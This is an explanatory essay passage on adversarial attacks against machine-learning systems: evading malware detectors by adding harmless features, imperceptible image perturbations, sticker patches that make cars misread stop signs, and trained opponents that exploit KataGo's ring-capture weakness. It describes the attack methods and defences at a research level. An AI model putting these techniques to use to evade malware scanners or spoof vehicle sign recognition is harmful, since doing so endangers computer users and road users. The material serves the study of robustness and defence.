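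The challenge set shows that some real malware passes about 70 file scans on its first day or so in public view, but not why. Some malware authors may have tested and altered their files until nothing flagged them, while others may have written unusual programs without considering learned models. The dataset also contains no information about infections or losses. It may leave out the most successful malware, because Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it in the later scan.

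### Monotonic models

The attacks on Cylance and DREBIN worked because harmless evidence could cancel malicious evidence. Incer and colleagues proposed a detector in which it cannot. Their model is monotonic, which means that the score never falls when a feature increases:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Here x and x' are the features of two files, and x ≤ x' means that every feature in x' is at least as large as the same feature in x. If a piece of malware scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, any version that keeps its features and adds others will also score at least 0.9 and still be detected. In a model that adds up weights, the simplest way to achieve this is to forbid negative weights. Incer and colleagues used decision trees with an equivalent restriction.

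The guarantee covers only changes that push features in the permitted direction, so the researchers examined which features an attacker could easily change. They kept library functions as features because adding an unused function to a program is easy, but removing one that the malware needs is hard. They dropped the network addresses that a program contacts because an attacker can switch to another server. They kept all or part of 8 of an earlier detector's 13 feature categories.

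*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that histograms are typically not monotonic. If features record each byte value's share of a file, adding bytes of one value reduces the shares of the others, so an attacker can shrink a suspicious feature without removing anything. The paper also proves that, with suitable processing of the features, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one. This suggests that the way to lose less detection performance to robustness is to find better features, since dropping the monotonicity restriction wouldn't help.

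Incer and colleagues trained and tested their detector on more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an ordinary model with unrestricted features. They call this "the cost of security". Whether it is worth paying depends on how many attackers add harmless content. If such additions always fooled the ordinary model, the monotonic one would catch more malware overall once roughly 13% to 17% of malware contained them. (The lower figure treats the drop as relative, and the higher one treats it as percentage points.)

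Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce the cost with a new design, MalSets. It converts each feature of an app into a list of 200 learned measurements, and for each measurement it keeps only the largest value found in the app:

$$f(S) = b + \sum_{j} w_j \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

S is the set of the app's features, φⱼ(s) is the value of measurement j for feature s, and b and the weights wⱼ are set in training. A new feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, and no weight is negative, so adding features cannot lower the score. None of the five attacks in the table succeeded against MalSets or the other monotonic detectors tested.

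The monotonic detectors lost between 18% and 65% of their F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught. MalSets lost 20%, falling from 48.1 out of 100 to 38.4, still the highest score of any monotonic detector in the test. Even 48.1 is modest, so a detector that nobody evades may still miss plenty of unaltered malware. When all the malware was altered but the ordinary version could learn from the altered apps each month, it scored 36.7, only slightly worse than MalSets.

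If a harmless app has every feature that a malicious one has, a monotonic detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it can't catch the malware without a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used 10,000 chosen features, but for only 3% when it used all the text that the measuring step extracted.

An attacker can still rewrite malware to remove or disguise its suspicious features. This takes more work than adding text and may break the program. Herzog and colleagues consider it feasible but did not test it. Poisoning also remains possible, because a monotonic model can still learn from false examples.

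The guarantee can also fail if the designers misjudge what is hard for attackers to change. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors would struggle to obtain a trusted digital signature, so their model could count a signature in a file's favour. But Microsoft reports that criminals have impersonated registered businesses to get signing certificates, and it found a trusted signature on LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in 2019. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures.

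### The model and the product around it

Microsoft added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018 and kept its ordinary models running alongside them. The company says the monotonic models catch less malware overall, but that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't show that attackers deliberately added harmless features to all that malware, since a malicious program may have such features for ordinary reasons.

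How much of the guarantee holds depends on how a product combines its models. Suppose a product averages two scores and blocks a file above 0.5. A piece of malware scores 0.9 on the ordinary model and 0.7 on the monotonic one, for an average of 0.8. Added text lowers the ordinary score to 0.1 and the average to 0.4, so the file passes even though the monotonic score hasn't changed. If the product instead blocked any file that scored above 0.5 on either model, it would still catch this one, but it would also block every harmless file that either model wrongly flags. Microsoft uses another learned model to combine its scores and doesn't say whether the result is monotonic.

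Besides learned scores, products use signatures, which catch known files, and reputation systems, which consider facts such as how many computers already have a file. These methods have different weaknesses. Skylight Cyber says that changing one byte of the password-stealing tool got it past more than half of the security products on the market, presumably because their signatures no longer matched. Cylance's model caught that version easily. The added text then fooled the model, but it would not have hidden the original code from a signature that searched for part of it.

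An attacker who buys a detector that works offline can test altered files in private until one passes. Microsoft runs many of its models on its own servers, so an attacker must either skip testing or test where Microsoft can watch and respond. This makes the result in the first row of Herzog and colleagues' table harder to achieve in practice, because even random additions need repeated answers from the detector.

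A product can also watch what a program does after it starts, when malware has to carry out its harmful actions. An attacker can add harmless activity to hide them, but *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same restriction to the record of a program's behaviour, so a new entry can raise the suspicion of malware but never lower it. The drawback is that ransomware may have encrypted some of the victim's files before its behaviour looks suspicious enough to block, whereas a static detector that recognised the file would have stopped it before it ran.

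## Image classifiers and altered road signs

An attacker can slightly change every pixel in a photograph and still have a usable picture, because a photograph has no function to break. Image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "stop sign", are very sensitive to some of these changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a neural network misclassify a picture. For some collections of photographs, the changes they found were too small to see.

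Random noise caused far fewer errors, even when it was strong enough to make a picture hard to read. The direction of the change therefore mattered more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different design or trained on different pictures. Attackers rely on this when they prepare an attack on a substitute model.

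### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a very simple model has the same weakness as a neural network. Researchers had first suspected that neural networks were vulnerable because they were complicated. The paper's argument starts with a linear model, which adds up its weighted inputs.

Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one, each by the full ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the total falls by

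$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a change of 0.03 per pixel is hard to notice, since it is about 8 of the 255 steps that an ordinary image file can record. With an average weight of 0.01, the total falls by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3. If the total is the log-odds that the picture shows a stop sign, a fall from +2 to −1 lowers the probability from 88% to 27%.

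Random changes mostly cancel out. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.03 at random and every weight had a magnitude of 0.01, the log-odds would typically shift by about 0.03, a hundredth as much as under the worst-case change.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. They tested this idea with the "fast gradient sign method", which calculates how each pixel affects the model's error and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases that error. When they altered handwritten digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, people could still read them, but one neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

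### Why models rely on fragile patterns

The success of such a crude method is good evidence that small effects add up in neural networks too, but the linear explanation is not exactly right. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the explanation held literally, the path from an original picture to its altered version would stay in one region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that these paths crossed many regions, and that paths in the direction of the attack tended to cross more than paths in random directions. A looser version of the explanation could still hold if the network responds to each pixel in similar ways across neighbouring regions.

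The linear calculation also doesn't explain why training leaves the model with weights that an attacker can exploit. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it passes very close to real pictures. For instance, if a corner pixel is black in every training picture, its weight has no effect during training, so nothing forces that weight to zero. The model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but an attacker who brightens the corner can push a picture across the boundary.

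On that account, the attacker exploits directions that contain no useful information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the exploited patterns are useful. They define a useful but "non-robust" feature as a measurement that predicts the right answer on ordinary pictures, but points to the wrong answer after a small, well-chosen change:

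$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,g(x)\,\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Here x is a picture, y is its true class (+1 or −1), g is the feature, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. E means the average over all pictures. If the average is positive, the feature tends to agree with the true class.

Such a feature is like the books in a pupil's home. A fine texture in a photograph might be a good sign that the photograph shows a cat, but it is far easier to add the texture than to add a cat.

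Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They gave each picture a random new label and altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it that label. A picture that was still plainly a dog might now carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures, and it classified unaltered test pictures well. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned from them how to recognise real cats.

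In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the patterns used by a network that already resisted attack. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way also gained considerable resistance. When they repeated this with patterns from an ordinary network, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the one used to build the pictures.

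These experiments support the claim that useful but fragile patterns cause some adversarial examples. The patterns also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since two networks trained for the same task may learn the same ones. The experiments do not rule out other causes. Ilyas and colleagues note that another researcher had built adversarial examples that did not use such patterns, so the boundary-tilting account could explain those.

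Two later papers question what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses tests in which people agreed with the machine's labels for altered pictures much more often than chance would predict, at least for two methods of altering them, so people may see more in some alterations than researchers had assumed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the account of Ilyas and colleagues by asking whether the patterns are still useful to models trained by other methods.

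### Training on altered pictures

If ordinary training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts well, one remedy is to attack the model while it learns. This is called adversarial training, and it replaces the usual goal of low average error with a low average error on the worst version of each picture:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

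The symbol θ stands for the model's internal numbers and L for its error. The inner step finds the permitted change δ that raises the error most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that error. Training repeats the two steps many times.

Goodfellow and colleagues generated altered pictures for adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, which takes little computation. Their network's error rate on pictures altered this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered pictures left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random changes rarely come close to the most harmful one. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified a picture, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so low confidence would not have been a reliable warning of a mistake.

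*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) strengthened the attack used during training with projected gradient descent, which changes a picture in many small steps and keeps the total change within the permitted limit. The paper argues that a network trained to resist this attack should resist any attack that relies on gradients. Larger networks and stronger attacks during training improved resistance to pictures prepared on substitute models.

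The protection depends on the changes used in training. According to *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), the published network for handwritten digits had trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and retraining it to resist larger changes failed. No method could work at every size, because with a change of 0.5 an attacker could turn every black and white pixel the same grey and erase the digit.

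RobustBench is a public leaderboard for such defences. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The strongest 2023 defence classified 93.27% of unaltered pictures correctly and 71.07% under attack, and it needed 50 million additional synthetic pictures for training. The attack therefore turned about 24% of the correct answers into wrong ones, even though the defenders knew in advance how large the changes could be.

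### Defences that only hid the weakness

Many other early defences looked better than they were because their inventors tested them against attacks designed for undefended models. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much fairer test because a real attacker may learn how the defence works.

Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities instead of plain labels. Existing attacks failed against it, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger ones and concluded that distillation "provides only limited value".

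*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found a common reason for such failures. The paper examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, and many of these defences made the gradient useless, but altered pictures that would fool the model still existed.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens. A defence may include a step with no useful gradient. It may add randomness, so that the gradient changes each time. Or it may pass the picture through so many rounds of calculation that the gradient shrinks almost to zero or grows extremely large.

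Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction, then check whether the resulting picture fools the complete system. Against a randomised defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

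The failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail, so a published figure for accuracy under attack is an upper limit that later attacks can lower. Researchers now judge defences for language models the same way. RobustBench runs a fixed set of attacks on every defence, so its figures are comparable, but the attacks aren't tailored to each defence. Its maintainers invite people to submit better or adaptive attacks, so even the 71.07% could fall.

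### Stickers on a stop sign

In the experiments described so far, the attacker could alter a digital file directly. A car's camera, however, photographs a sign from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this would defeat most attacks. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate the view from a car a few metres from a full-sized sign.

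At 0.5 metres, a detector recognised 65% of unaltered signs but only 29% of signs altered with a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. At 1.5 metres, it recognised 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. This is a rather weak test, because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance. One attack, which altered signs to fool a separate classifier, worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, recognition was 7% for these signs, compared with 30% for unaltered signs.

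Lu and colleagues had used attacks designed for a single view. They asked whether an alteration could be made to work from most views, and suggested that, if not, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The answer came the same month. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, searched for one pattern that would work on average across many photographs of a sign:

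$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda \lVert M\delta \rVert + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(f(x_k + T_k(M\delta)),\, y^{*}\big)$$

δ is the pattern, and M confines it to chosen patches of the sign. Each xₖ is one of K photographs, and Tₖ shifts and turns the pattern to match the view in that photograph. J measures how far the model f is from giving y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants, and λ sets the penalty for a large pattern. A further term, left out here, favours colours a printer can reproduce.

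The best-known version used black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit every time. They then filmed it with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A similar attack on a second classifier, with an 80 km/h limit as the target, succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled frames. Both classifiers labelled an unaltered sign correctly in the corresponding tests.

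This was a strong reply to the objection about moving cameras, but the experiment was far from an attack on a car. Eykholt and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves, had full access to them, and cut the sign out of each frame by hand. When they used roughly random cuts instead, the average success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time.

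The effect on a driving decision would have depended on how a car used the scores. In the 15 stationary photographs of the stickers, the first classifier's confidence in the speed limit ranged from 37% to 79%. A car that ignored readings below 80% would not have accepted the false speed limit, although it would not have recognised a stop sign either. The experiment showed that the stickers changed the classifier's output, but it did not test the effect on a vehicle's decisions.

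A car also has to find the sign in the scene before it can classify it. Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on detectors, which search a whole picture for objects, and found that the stickers did not fool them, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). A few months later, in December 2017, three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that they had fooled two standard detectors, some of the time with physical objects. They needed large alterations, which a passer-by would be more likely to notice.

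### Tests on production cars

Research on real cars soon followed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. But a single successful attack doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. One car recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed-limit signs. They tried to hide these signs from the cars with printed patches, using the method of Eykholt and colleagues and two later methods from 2019 and 2022.

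They had no access to the cars' models, so they prepared each attack on two public substitutes. Three methods, two substitutes and five pairings of a car with a sign gave 30 combinations, and they drove past the sign three times for each:

| Method | Success on other research models, from the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
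| 2019 method | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 method | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, but none of the attacks hid the speed-limit sign from it.

Patches designed on a public model could defeat some deployed cars, as the laboratory results had predicted, but those results were a poor guide to which attacks would work. The method that transferred best between research models failed on every car, even though its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle. One car was fooled every time by the method with the worst laboratory record.

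Three runs are too few to measure a success rate, because an attack that worked half the time would fail all three one time in eight. Bad luck is much less likely to explain all 28 failed combinations. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

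### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from spatial memorization, in which a car that has detected a sign keeps it in memory until the car has passed the sign's location. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there.

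To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign. To make the car see a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If there are k separate chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the overall probabilities are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,k}, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1-(1-p)^{k}$$

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of fooling the classifier in each of five frames. Hiding a sign requires fooling it in all five, which happens about 3% of the time, while making a false sign appear requires fooling it in at least one, which happens about 97% of the time. A laboratory test that averaged over the frames would measure a 50% success rate for both.

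Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements from research models. With full access to the model, the method of Eykholt and colleagues hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was only 6.6%. For the 2019 method, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. Without access to the target model, the 2019 method had an estimated success rate of 64.2% for creating a false sign and 12.4% for hiding a sign.

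But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed to detect the stop sign had a memory. The formula also treats the chances as independent, which is unlikely when the same camera views the same patch. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the cars' software, and they leave the causes to later work.

The test's low speed may also have made hiding a sign look harder than it would be on a road. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at that speed, but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. Suppose the car has one chance per second to store the sign, and the attack has an 80% probability of succeeding each time. By the formula, the attack would hide the sign about 5% of the time at 5 mph and 64% of the time at 30 mph. The 6.67%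 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the success rate at normal driving speeds.

A more recent experiment supports the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test of specially designed false signs on two commercial systems from leading car brands. The researchers drove past the signs ten times in each scenario, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. They ran the test on one sunny afternoon, so it gives little evidence of how well the signs would work in rain or darkness.

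### From the dashboard to the road

Both studies of production cars judged success by what the car displayed. This is stronger evidence than a research classifier's output because it shows what a driver would see in a finished product. Harm would depend on how the car or driver then responded in traffic, which neither test measured. A driver who sees the real stop sign can ignore a blank dashboard, but a car that brakes automatically for a false 5 km/h limit could cause a collision behind it. Neither Eykholt and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe anyone using an altered sign maliciously on a public road.

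An attacker also has simpler options. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove, cover or paint over it, which also works on human drivers and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who wants cars to slow down can put up a convincing copy of a real speed-limit sign. A calculated pattern is worth the extra effort mainly when the attacker wants cars to misread a sign that people still read correctly, so that nobody reports it. The attacker would also need to know which cars use the road, since the patches that worked every time on one of Wang and colleagues' cars had no effect on the other car that recognised stop signs.

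## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple tricks

The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any person, yet they have lost to opponents who made only legal moves. Corrupted inputs or models that are not yet good enough might explain the mistakes of image classifiers, but they don't explain these losses.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and Go programs have grown stronger since (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*).

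*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits.

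KataGo learned by playing against itself, which gives some reason to expect robustness. If one copy finds a weakness, the other loses games until training corrects it. But capability and robustness are different quantities:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\big[W(\pi,\sigma)\big], \qquad R(\pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} W(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here π is the program's way of playing, σ is an opponent's, and W(π, σ) is the share of games the program wins. Capability, C, is the average of W over the usual range of opponents, D. Robustness, R, is the lowest value of W against any opponent in Σ, the set of all allowed opponents. A perfect player that played each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone.

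### Training an opponent for one target

Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see the network's weights or gradients.

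The attacker started with a random network and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions that KataGo's developers had published. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker took one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the computer rules being used, so the attacker could pass too and win. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. A commenter on the forum thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* objected that KataGo would have won under human rules, but later said the matter was less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues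 reply that KataGo had trained under the rules they used, and that they had switched off its options for human-style passing.

That answers the objection that the set-up was unfair, but the trick stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 or more visits. KataGo also won all 1,000 test games when the researchers added a hand-written rule against passing early. They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the rule in place.

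### A ring of stones

The second attacker opens badly and lets KataGo build a large lead. The attacker places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside, captures all of it and wins. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, and often collapsed one move before the capture.

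More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are imprecise. The 72% comes from 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, the attacker was winning more often than not against a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer.

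Search helps because it can reveal the capture before it is too late. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The attacker partly made up for this by setting longer traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo used much less search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

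The ring itself seems to confuse the network. When the researchers changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the state of the game, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that works on ordinary groups but fails on ring-shaped ones.

In these games, KataGo's network receives an accurate description of the board, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. In the formula for the attacker's problem, A(x) contains only what the rules allow. Wang and colleagues contrast this with another group's attack, which made KataGo play badly at low search by adding two stones to a position. An attacker who could place an opponent's stones would have easier ways to win. A model can therefore be vulnerable without corrupted inputs, though the inputs may have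 to be unusual, since such rings are rare in normal play.

### Why ordinary players beat the attacker

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the ring attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the passing attacker by more than 250 points each time, according to the team's game records, *Human games*. The researchers also let the public play the ring attacker online for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

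The attacker gives up most of the board to set its trap. A person who notices the danger saves the ring and keeps the lead, and the attacker has no other skill it could use to catch up. The attacker was also at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted people's replies as if they were KataGo's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the attacker, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker's wins are therefore evidence of a hidden weakness in KataGo. An opponent that won by playing better Go would only have shown that KataGo could improve.

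### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. On a public server, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program there at the time, JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes him calling the method "not super-difficult" to learn.

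Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another leading program, when it was using 100,000 search visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). It kept predicting KataGo's replies even though these programs replied differently, whereas a person could adjust. Two programs can therefore fully share a weakness even when an attack trained on one rarely beats the other.

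### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded first. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) started from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This is a form of adversarial training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how well it held up against new attackers, along with two other defences. A dash marks a setting without a reported figure:

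| Defence | New attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
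| Different network design | Adapted ring attack | – | – | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added this attack and the newer ring attack to its practice positions. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker further, using less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo, and that attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

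For the second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. Training the defence took the equivalent of 282 days on one graphics processor, and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker, but each new one found another version of the ring. These versions look nearly the same to a person, because the remedy is always to capture the small group inside the ring first. The network apparently did not learn that general rule.

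This defence made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. More training might still have helped, since the original attacker made little progress for hundreds of processor-days before it suddenly improved. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended version beat the defended one in 66% of games with equal search.

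The third defence tested Wu's explanation. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, which might encourage a local method of judging groups. Tseng and colleagues built a program around a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack beat it too, although adapting the attacker took roughly 70% as much computing as training the new program. The result counts against convolution as the cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents equal to itself may never learn what happens to rings.

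The latest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the tests left out a larger type of network that KataGo began releasing that month. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing agent fails, without having to train an opponent. Finding failures with less computing would help attackers, but it could also help defenders, who in the nine-round experiment spent most of their computing on the attacks.

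### How far capability helps

Greater capability did remove some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tested programs that played random legal moves, either anywhere or around the edge of the board. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to them. The newest network lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge player and fewer to the others. With four visits of search, it was hard to beat this way.

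The ring attack worked against strong networks but transferred poorly to a very early one. The early network seems to have made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them saved its stones. A stronger network makes fewer such moves, so it is more exposed when it misevaluates a position.

Capability and robustness are thus related, but capability does not guarantee robustness. KataGo at 4,096 visits was better than any human but won only 2.7% of its games against the ring attacker, while a perfect player would have won at least half. It had become extremely good at beating opponents like itself, which is what its training rewarded.

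### From Go to less convenient targets

Go gives an attacker unusually good conditions. The target was frozen, so a weakness found one day was still there the next. The attacker could practise as much as its owners' computing budget allowed, which was about a million games, or six years of computing on one graphics processor. The rules scored every game exactly, and losing had no consequences for the attacker. A Go program's output is also its decision, so a bad output leads directly to a loss on the board.

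Few of the other systems offer all of this. EPSS, for example, gives each flaw only one new score a day, and a spam filter may retrain while a spammer is still testing it.

But an attacker needs these conditions mainly to discover a weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before their program found it. Pelrine could then use it against a stranger's program with little practice. The same could happen elsewhere if an attacker can experiment on a similar system in private, as Skylight Cyber did with its copy of Cylance, and can exploit the weakness with a strategy that people understand. It would be harder if the weakness depended on one model's exact numbers.

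Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a defence. The programs play far better than people, the attacker has only a few hundred possible moves each turn, and playing well against tricks does not in principle require playing worse against anyone else. If defences fail even here, they may do worse in messier settings. This is a fair warning about learned models, but less so about whole products, because a Go program has no second system or analyst to check its moves.

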